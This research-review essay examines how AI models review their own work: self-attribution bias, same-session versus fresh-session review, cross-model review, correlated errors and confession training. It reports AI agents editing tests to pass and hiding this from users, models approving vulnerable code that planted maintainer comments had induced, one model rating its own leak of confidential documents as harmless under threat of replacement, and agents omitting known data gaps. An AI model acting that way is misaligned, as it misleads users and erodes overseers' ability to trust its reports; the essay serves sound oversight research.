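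Higher accuracy does not always mean that the model found its errors. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-level test. But the breakdown from Stav and colleagues shows that it abandoned 63% of its right answers and made up for this with new right answers on other questions, which looks more like a second attempt than a review. They did not compare the second pass with a majority vote either, so the earlier objection about extra responses still applies.

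Many current models reconsider their work before they reply, but this rarely changes the result. *First Try Matters* (2025) looked at what reasoning models write after they first reach a candidate answer. Most of this text reaffirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

A model can also fix errors it didn't detect, like the models that reached the right total without naming the wrong line. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% of them.

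### Rating the same patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues had 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate their own patches, which were left unchanged. A model rated its patch in the turn that produced it, in the next turn (the previous-turn format) or in a new context, where a user message contained the patch and didn't suggest that the model had written it. Ratings in the new context are the baseline for measuring self-attribution bias.

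For code correctness they used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. They picked problems that a weaker model had failed, to get enough broken patches, and ran each project's tests to find out which patches worked. GPT-5 then rated its own patches. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same turn. It therefore misranked about 1 in 100 pairs of a working and a broken patch in a new context, and about 11 in 100 in the same turn. The AUROC fell because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones.

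GPT-5 could tell its good patches from its bad ones in a new context, so an inability to judge them cannot explain why it did worse in the same conversation. A general preference for familiar text cannot explain it either, because the patches were just as familiar in the new context. The drop in AUROC is more informative than the starting value of 0.99. That value is surprisingly high for a reviewer that predicts test results without running the tests, and it would be unwise to expect it on other work.

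In another experiment, the researchers added comments to the project files that looked like a maintainer's notes and that told the model to do something unsafe, such as building a database query that an attacker could exploit. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked it to rate each patch's risk and say whether to approve it. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely. This matters more to an overseer than a change in average ratings, because each extra approval lets a known vulnerability through.

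For the computer-use data, the researchers wrote 200 situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails, and asked models to rate the risk of an action from 0 to 10. They also used simulations in which an assistant under threat of replacement can forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak at 9 or 10 in a new context and at 0 when the leak was its own action. Large reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

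Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference to its ratings. The researchers put the patch in a user message and said that the model had written it, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. So the bias comes from the layout of the conversation, and a developer can't remove it just by deleting the words "your patch" from the request.

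Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of its code, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either. In the experiments on planted errors, by contrast, reasoning models usually did much better. Those errors mostly had a definite correction that a model could work out, whereas a risk rating leaves more room for judgment.

The tests used single actions and short conversations, so they do not show how the bias develops over a long session with many edits. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

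### Why tests on other authors' work mislead

Developers usually start testing a reviewer with a fixed set of patches of known quality, most of them written by other models or people. Khullar and colleagues found that such a test can miss the bias almost entirely. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as Claude's own.

That comparison has two weaknesses. It changes the reviewer as well as the reviewer's relation to the author. The paper also gives a figure of 0.99 for same-turn reviews of other authors' work, after stating that it presents no such results. Better evidence comes from a grid in which each model rated patches by every model. The inflated ratings were concentrated where models rated their own patches.

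Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer tests a reviewer by putting 100 broken patches by other authors into the reviewer's own turn. The reviewer rates five of them 8 or higher and 20 of them 6 or 7. The developer sets the approval threshold at 8, expecting to accept 5% of broken patches. In use, however, the reviewer rates its own broken patches two points higher, so those that would otherwise have scored 6 or 7 also pass. It therefore accepts 25% of broken patches, five times the expected rate.

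The bias sometimes persisted on work the models had not produced, as in the 200 computer-use situations. In a test with essays by other authors, the average shift ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B, and seven of the ten models became harsher. Results from other authors' work can therefore be wrong even about the direction of the bias.

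### What makes a patch the model's own

These results look odd because a model has only the tokens in its context and no record of having written them. In the previous-turn format, the experimenters removed the reasoning that led to the patch and reinserted the patch as text, but the model still treated its own patch differently from another model's patch in the same place.

The difference must lie in the text. A model's own patch is one that the model would itself have been likely to write at that point, so each token tends to match what the model was predicting. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models respond to this. They measured entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about its next token:

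*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible token, and the sum runs over all of them. Entropy is 0 if the model gives one token all the probability and about 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly between two.

Five models read answers to the same 20 questions, including their own answers and those of the other four. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the others'. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest when the text appeared in the model's own turn. The gap was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and in the version of Llama not yet trained to act as an assistant. An internal signal of how surprising the latest token was seems to be part of the mechanism, because changing that signal changed the entropy of the output.

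"Own output" can therefore mean text in the model's own turn that the model finds unusually predictable, a definition that doesn't depend on memory. On this reading, the bias is strong only when both conditions hold. GPT-5 rated its own patches accurately when they appeared in a user message, and other models' patches gained little from being placed in the reviewer's turn. The two causes described at the start, leniency towards the model's own turn and a liking for familiar text, may work together here.

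The link is a conjecture, since G. and Lindsey measured certainty about the next token, not leniency. But it would explain why telling a model "you wrote this" has so little effect, since that changes neither the role of the text nor how predictable it is. G. and Lindsey also found that models use a different mechanism when asked directly whether they wrote a passage.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments on inserted text, a model's ability to flag a passage as foreign barely correlated (0.08) with its tendency to resist the passage's argument. Claude Opus 4.6 even denied writing most of its own successful coding work. A model's statements about authorship are therefore a poor guide to whether authorship will affect its review.

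### Judging one's own proof

Developers of systems that write mathematical proofs have run into the same problem. *QED* (2026) reports that a model that wrote and checked a proof in a single session tended to accept its own arguments, even flawed ones. When a separate call to the same model checked the proof without the earlier conversation, it still often missed subtle flaws. These are the developers' impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that a fresh session solves only part of the problem, as one would expect if author and reviewer also make the same errors.

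Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to train the fault away. Their model tended to declare its proofs correct when asked to write and assess them in one go, even where a separately trained checker easily found flaws. They then rewarded it for honest assessment as well as for good proofs. Leaving aside a requirement about format, the reward was

*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

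where *s* is the checker's score for the proof (0, 0.5 or 1), *s*′ is the score the model gives itself and *m* is the quality of its written assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets nothing. If it admits that the proof is worthless and explains why, it gets up to 0.24.

After this training, the model could usually identify the real gaps in proofs it had failed to complete. When it scored its own 32 attempts at a problem and picked the best, its choices were much better than average. The checker that supplied the training rewards also judged most of these results, although human experts marked the best competition proofs. A model's leniency when it reviews its work in the same turn therefore comes at least partly from training, and developers can reduce it where they have a reliable way to score the work.

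### Looking for planted errors in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of how well errors are found in the same conversation and in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. For example, a program for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day, and a script credited the wrong company with inventing a software standard.

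The same model reviewed each piece in four ways, three times over:

| Review by the same model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The F1 values are averages over the individual reviews, so they differ slightly from values calculated from the other two columns. A fresh session scored 1.5 points higher than a single same-conversation review, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = .26). Its advantage over a second review in the same conversation was statistically significant (*p* = .004).

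The model also found largely the same errors in both kinds of session. In a later analysis of the same records, Song measured the overlap between pairs of reviews by dividing the number of errors that both found by the number that either found. The overlap was 59.9% for a same-conversation review paired with a fresh one, 52.2% for two fresh reviews, and 61.8% for two same-conversation reviews. If the conversation had blinded the model to particular errors, it should have found different ones in a fresh session.

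### A corrected claim and incomplete records

The first version of Song's paper claimed much more. It reported that a fresh session was significantly better than every alternative and that the ranking held in all three runs. The second version withdraws this. The tests had used only the first run, and the fresh session came first only in that one:

| F1 by run | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
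| Fresh session, finished work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same conversation | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded (19.4%) |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Second review in the same conversation | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Song excluded one run because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files, so he could not confirm that a model had written them. With that run included, the fresh session would have been significantly better than a single same-conversation review (*p* = .043). Excluding the run was clearly right, but the result should not be relied on when its significance depends on one doubtful run.

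The remaining records are not much better documented. They contain no raw model output, and in several runs all 30 files have the same time stamp. Nobody recorded the prompts that the reviewing sessions actually received. Song describes these runs as unverified rather than known to be clean, and he deserves credit for publishing the audit.

The scoring also adds uncertainty. A program compared each reported problem with the planted errors and gave 3 points for the exact line, up to 4 for shared keywords and 1 for the right type of error. Any score of 2 or more counted as a match. A report that pointed to the right line but described something else would have counted. A perfect description without a line number would have failed if it shared no keywords with the Korean answer key. This could well have happened, because the reviews from fresh sessions were mostly in English, while the same-conversation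 reviews were in Korean. When a review reported a real defect that Claude had introduced by accident, the program counted it as a false alarm. Song did not check the matches by hand.

### Reviewing a second time

Song's best-supported finding is that a second review in the same conversation does worse than a review in a fresh session. The instruction for the second review may account for part of this. It told the model that it might have missed something and asked it to concentrate on parts it had not pointed out before. A model that follows this instruction will leave out errors it has already found, so its second list will look worse than its first even if the two together are useful.

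Pooling the lists makes the gap much less clear. In the first run, a first and a second same-conversation review together found 53 of the 150 errors. Two fresh-session reviews together found between 45 and 64, depending on which runs one combines. So the data do not show that a developer who keeps both lists gains by moving the second review to a fresh session. The second same-conversation review did have the lowest precision of the four, though, so a larger share of the reports someone has to read were false alarms.

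Song (2026) reports a separate experiment in *More Rounds, More Noise*, in which a fresh-session reviewer questioned the author, read the replies and reviewed the work again. Recall rose by 8 percentage points, but false alarms rose by 62% and F1 fell from 37.6% to 30.3%. A second review done without access to the first had the lowest F1, at 26.3%. Song suggests that reviewers who run out of real errors to report invent some, and that those who have read an exchange with the author start to criticize the exchange instead of the work.

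The single-review score of 37.6% is close to the 37.2% of the one good run above and far from the other two, so repeated review may look harmful partly because it is being compared with an unusually lucky first pass. The increase in false alarms is easier to believe, because asking again implies that there is more to find, much as older models took "Are you sure?" as a sign that they were wrong.

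### Ratings and lists of errors

Khullar and colleagues found a clear advantage for reviewing in a new context, and Song found almost none. The results are compatible, mainly because the studies measured different things. Khullar and colleagues used ratings, and a reviewer can give a generous rating without overlooking any errors. A model might see the same weakness in a patch in both contexts but rate the patch 5 in one and 8 in the other. Song's reviewers had to list specific errors under five headings, with a location for each. This leaves less room for generosity, although a lenient reviewer could still decide that a doubtful line was not worth reporting.

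Song's same-conversation review also lacked the conditions under which the bias is strongest. In Song's prompt, the flawed work arrived in a new user message after the original conversation rather than in the model's own turn. The errors came from other sessions, and the conversation may have contained the original version without them, which the reviewer could have compared with the flawed one. Khullar and colleagues would predict little bias here. Scores for the same kind of review also varied by as much as 13 points from run to run, so Song's experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

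No study here tests a setup that many developers use, in which a model lists the errors in work that it wrote and that is still in its own turn. Until one does, the case for a fresh session is strongest where the reviewer gives a score or decides whether something may run. For a list of errors, the expected gain is small, but a fresh review also takes little compute. Song estimates that it reads about 5,000 tokens, against more than 50,000 in a typical working conversation, although reusing stored computation narrows the difference in compute.

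## Choosing between the same model and a different one as reviewer

A fresh session removes the conversation, but the reviewer still has the same training as the author, so it may repeat the author's mistakes and favor text that resembles its own. A different model solves the first problem only if it makes different mistakes, and the second only if it judges the author's text less generously than the author would.

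### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

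Suppose a reviewer answers each question itself and approves the author's answer if the two match. It will accept a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. If it also fails half of the questions that the author got wrong (an invented figure) and picks the same option as the author on 60% of those, it will accept 30% of the wrong answers. If it instead picked at random among three wrong options, it would accept about 17%. The author model, answering again in a fresh session, would usually repeat its answers and so accept nearly all of the wrong ones.

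Kim and colleagues tried this kind of review by using one model as the judge of the others, with its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In the regression for the 71 models, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree about 60% of the time when both were wrong. If each were one standard deviation more accurate, they would agree about 74% of the time. Two leading models from different companies may therefore still make the same mistakes.

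The comparison with random choice makes the models look more alike than they are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two strangers would also often pick the same one. Errors in the answer key could contribute too, because two models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as making the same mistake. The 60% figure does not apply to code review, because there are many more ways to get a patch or a report wrong than a question with three wrong options.

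### Early evidence of self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose between two summaries of a news article, one of them the model's own. The models tended to prefer their own summaries to those by other models or people. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the experimenters trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognizing their own text, their preference for it rose or fell in proportion.

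Swapping the order of the two summaries also made GPT-4 reverse its choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over both orders, but they had no independent measure of how good each summary was, so a model that preferred its own summaries might have been right that they were better.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested eight models on conversations in which people had already chosen the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models, three of which underrated their own answers.

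Wataoka and colleagues attributed the bias to familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average surprisal per token, so if a model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Most of the open models they tested favored low-perplexity text more than people did, and at a given perplexity, whether the model had written the text made little difference. The researchers could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias.

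### Separating bias from better answers

Later researchers looked for ways to tell unfair preference from good judgment. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes taking the score a model gives its own answer and subtracting a "gold" judgment, an independent estimate of the answer's quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answer was right.

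In one study, strong models mostly preferred their own answers for good reason. Qwen2.5-72B compared pairs of mathematics solutions in which one was its own and exactly one was right. When it chose its own solution, it was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, it still chose it in 86% of cases. Both figures can be true because its own solution was seldom wrong.

The 86% may be weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a model that cannot solve a problem may find a wrong solution convincing no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. For each problem the judge had got wrong, they replaced the judge's solution with another model's wrong solution and repeated the comparison. Any preference that remained could not be due to the judge having written the solution.

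In the repeat of the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions an average 54.1% probability of being the better one. This was 20.0 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong solutions, so well over half of its apparent bias did not come from having written them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability was 32.9%, slightly lower than for other models' wrong solutions. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

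Some bias remained, mostly in larger models. On factual questions, 7 of 11 models still favored their own wrong answers significantly more than other models' wrong answers. The control may also remove too much. If a model favors text that resembles its own, it will also favor another model's similar mistake, and the subtraction will cancel that part of the preference. The 10.4% is therefore an estimate of how much a model favors its own work in particular, and the effect of general familiarity could be larger.

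### Self-preference with objective criteria

One might expect precise criteria to eliminate the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models to judge whether an answer met specific requirements that a program could check, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. For each judge they calculated

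self-preference ratio = wrong acceptance rate on its own work ÷ average wrong acceptance rate on unrelated models' work

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On simple instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and few differed significantly from it. On code, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5.

Despite its large ratio, GPT-5 judged code more accurately than any other model, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It must have accepted fewer than 5% of other models' failures, since it cannot have accepted more than 100% of its own, and that small denominator makes the ratio large. The published interval of 16.6 to 24.6 also understates the uncertainty, because it was calculated as if every test were independent. GPT-5's programs failed only about 330 of the 5,685 tests, and many of those failures presumably came from the same few programs.

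Strong models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to spot. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. GPT-5 was still more likely to accept its own failures than the other model's, by a factor of 7.1 for gpt-oss-120B and 5.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Difficulty therefore probably does not explain the whole effect. But GPT-5 may have made the same mistake when checking its program as when writing it, which would be a shared error rather than favoritism.

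Perplexity did not explain the effect in the nine open models where the researchers could measure it. The ratio on code was still 1.5 among each judge's most predictable texts. Self-recognition explained the effect better, with a ratio of 1.9 for programs that a model identified as its own and 0.7 for those it did not. But the experiments on inserted text showed that models sometimes identify work as their own because it looks successful. A model that wrongly judges that a program works may be more likely to identify it as its own, so recognition may not be the cause.

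The studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, whereas Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects after applying their control. In Pombal and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged simple instructions more accurately with more reasoning (92%, up from 84%), but its self-preference ratio rose from 1.0 to about 1.6. Reasoning probably makes a judge more accurate overall without making it as strict with its own work as with others'.

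### What a review adds

Verifier gain, the measure that Lu and colleagues use for how much better approved work is than unreviewed work, depends on three rates. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that the reviewer accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

gain = *at* ÷ (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*) − *a*

In an invented example, an author gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones, or 54. If it also accepts half of the 40 wrong answers, 54 of the 74 accepted answers are correct, or 73%, a gain of 13 percentage points over the author's 60%. If it accepts only 20% of the wrong answers, or 8, then 54 of the 62 accepted answers are correct, or 87%, a gain of 27 points.

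The gain depends on the ratio of *f* to *t*, so it doesn't measure how many correct answers the reviewer rejects. A reviewer that accepted 9% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones would also have a gain of 13 points. The gain also can't exceed 1 − *a*, so an author who is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from any reviewer.

Lu and colleagues chose this measure because developers often have a model try again until a reviewer accepts its answer. Across 144 pairings of author and reviewer, they found that verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well when the author had up to ten attempts per problem, and less well when it had only three.

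### Checking by the same family and by others

The main experiment tested 37 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems. Each model checked its own answers, answers from other models in its family (such as a larger Qwen3 model checking a smaller one) and answers from other families. The reviewer received only the problem and the answer, as in a fresh session. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

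Part of this difference probably comes from which models wrote the answers. When a strong model checks its own answers, there are few errors to remove, and those are subtle. When it checks answers from other families, many come from weaker models, which make more errors and more obvious ones. Pombal and colleagues found that judges of code were also less accurate on the failures of stronger models. The averages therefore overstate how much a developer would gain by replacing a strong model's self-review with a review by an equally strong model from another family.

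Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were by turning each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content and comparing the lists. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers when their solutions were more similar to the author's, both within families and between them. Between families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. This fits both self-preference and shared errors, because two models that reason alike will find the same arguments convincing and tend to make mistakes in the same places.

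Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training and found that it widened the gap between self-review and cross-model review. After training, the models solved more problems, but they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-review. Their gain from reviewing other model families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3. This gain is easier to interpret because the other families' answers had not changed, so the reviewer must have improved. In self-review, the answers had improved too, which left fewer and probably harder errors to catch.

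Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from self-review because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The research on the word "wait" showed that such phrases are weak evidence of real checking. A simpler version of the explanation may still be right. The errors left in a finished answer are the ones the model missed on its best attempt, so the same model will tend to find few of them when it looks again.

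### Which tasks are easier to check

The choice of reviewer matters less if the task makes errors hard for everyone to find. In Lu and colleagues' data, reviews helped most on school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and a logic task. Stav and colleagues saw their largest gains from a second pass on a similar logic task. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, however long it took to solve. Multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) has no such shortcut for a model that works by hand, and reviews helped less there.

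Reviews also added less on questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge. Someone who does not know which enzyme a drug blocks cannot check the answer by reasoning harder. On tasks like these, a second model helps only if it knows something the first does not, or if it can look up the fact.

### One different reviewer or two reviews by the same model

Lu and colleagues tested answers to set problems. For longer work, the most relevant experiment is the one in which Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, although its records are incomplete. Song also gave the work to three models from other companies. The table shows their average F1, with the author model in a fresh session for comparison:

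| Reviewer | Finished work only | With the original request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the author) | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

The best result from another model was not significantly higher than the author model's 28.6%, but the experiment was too small to show that the two are equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, did no better than the author model. A developer who replaces self-review with review by a small, cheap model from another company may therefore gain nothing.

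The results were better when Song combined two reviews. In the first run, one fresh-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. Other combinations of runs gave lower figures, but even the worst mixed pair (44.7%) did slightly better than the best pair of Claude reviews.

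Most of this advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Its single review in that run found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces where every review had succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = .18).

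Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Of the 85 errors that the mixed pair found, both models found 35, GPT-5.4 alone found 29 and Claude alone found 21. The pair would have found about 96 if the models had missed errors independently of each other, so the second model helped less than a reviewer with unrelated blind spots would have. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that models tend to fail together.

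The advantage also depended on the kind of work. On code, Claude's fresh-session reviews had the highest F1, 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 when it had the original request and 29.8% when it did not. On tutorials, the other models did better. All six combinations of other model and available information scored between 30.1% and 42.1%, while none of the four kinds of review by Claude scored above 24.5%. Each category contained only ten pieces by one author, and Song did not test these differences for significance. This is too little evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason for developers to test code and documents separately.

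Another model also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song classified 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms as cases where the reviewer relied on its own training instead of the work in front of it. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent. A reviewer with older training data would often make this mistake when checking code that uses recent software.

### A better reviewer or a different one

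Claude wrote everything in Song's experiment, so the results cannot show how much of GPT-5.4's success came from being a different model and how much from being a better reviewer. Even the weakest outside model reviewed the tutorials better than Claude did, which hints that being a different model helps in itself. But that model might just be good at reviewing tutorials, and Claude never reviewed tutorials it hadn't written.

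An experiment could separate reviewing skill from the effect of authorship by having two models write the same kinds of work and review both their own and each other's. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A finds 40% of the errors in its own work and 50% of those in model B's, while B finds 35% in its own and 45% in A's. A is the better reviewer, averaging 45% against B's 40%. Both also find 10 points more in the other's work than in their own. The two sets of errors are equally hard to find on average (42.5% found in each), so that difference is the benefit of not being the author.

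Pombal and colleagues did something similar with medical conversations, using the majority verdict of five models as the standard. After they subtracted each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 still rated its own answers between 4 and 5 points too high on a 100-point scale. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, overrated its own by about 11 points. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B showed almost no self-preference. The right choice therefore depends on the model, and replacing a reviewer that has little self-preference with a weaker model could make the review worse.

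### Panels and teams of agents

Some developers use several reviewers and take a majority vote. When Pombal and colleagues combined five models from different families, GPT-5's self-preference ratio on code fell from 20.2 to 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. Some bias remained, partly because the judges made the same mistakes. They agreed more than chance would predict even on requirements that every model's answer had failed, where any pass was a mistake. Across nearly 2,500 possible panels, a panel's results were more closely related to its members' accuracy than to the number of families it included.

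Adding reviewers can also fail for reasons unrelated to what they know. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one manager divided a programming task among eight coders. Each agent in a team was a copy of the same Claude model with its own conversation. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both requirements was impossible.

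Teams tended to give up more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's. The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each coder's part before it counted as finished. The reviewer was a separate agent, another coder, or the manager. They also tried all three with the reviewer told to test the part's effect on the whole system and ask for changes if it was unsafe. None of these arrangements reliably brought the team back to the level of a single agent.

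Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it. On average across five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's. Controlling for those three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points. In a second task, a system for recommending news articles, the same behaviors explained only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

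This analysis did not include the teams with reviewers, so why review failed is partly a guess. A reviewer who approves one module has little reason to run the whole program, but the reviewers with safety instructions had a reason and still did not close the gap. The most reliable approach was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the complete system, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

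Every team used a single model, so the experiment does not show whether reviewers from another company would have done better. Lack of ability probably does not explain the failures, because the same model usually made safer choices when it worked alone. A different model might fail in the same way if its only job were to approve one part.

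## When the author's own knowledge helps the review

A reviewer who did not write the work lacks what the author learned while writing it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add monthly billing to a shop's software. The developer does not specify which time zone to use for the end of the month, so the agent guesses. The agent also skips an instruction to update the help pages, and adds an odd-looking line because one old customer record would otherwise crash the program. A second model that receives only the patch has little reason to question the time zone, cannot know that the help pages should have been updated, and may report the odd line as a defect.

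Much of this knowledge is in the conversation, so the developer could give the second model the whole log. But the log may not include the reasoning in which the agent made its guess. The agent can supply that reasoning only if it knows about the fault and will report it.

### Knowing about a fault and reporting it

Agents usually know when they are taking a shortcut. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) covers 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated. In one, a test wrongly expected three words in "hello world", and the agent edited the test file. In 454 episodes (97%), the agent's reasoning showed that it knew what it was doing, and in 163 it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. In 159 (34%), the agent knew it was cheating but did not disclose this in its report to the user. Because all these episodes involved cheating, they can't be used to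 estimate how often agents notice their honest mistakes.

Whether a model mentions a fault also depends on the prompt. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol logs in which an agent had sent a broad data query that never returned. Each log ended with a user's question that required the missing data. When Rocchia asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs. When it answered the user's question instead, 73 of 100 answers left the problem out. Adding "Be honest in your response" cut that number to 9, although most answers still used the old data, now with a caveat.

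Rocchia also asked the model to attach a structured record with a place for unresolved matters. In 70 of 100 cases, the model wrote in the record that nothing remained open. In the other 30, it mentioned the missing data in both the record and the answer, so the record added nothing new. A model that can identify a gap when asked will often not volunteer it, although the logs in this test were synthetic and not the model's own work, and the direct question named the kind of fault to look for.

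### Training a model to confess

In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train this reluctance away in a version of GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a "confession", a report in which it lists every instruction its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult decisions. A separate grading model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep any reward it got for cheating and earn more by admitting it.

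The grading model can be fooled, so the model might learn to lie in its confessions as well. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honesty to earn more reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. The trick then earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can easily show how the trick worked, and the grader can easily check it, so an admission is likely to succeed more than half the time.

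In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of its actual length, and then admitted in its confession that it had not kept to the counts. As training went on, such tricks fooled the grader more often, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure to comply.

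In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all runs, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, it would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half the runs, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

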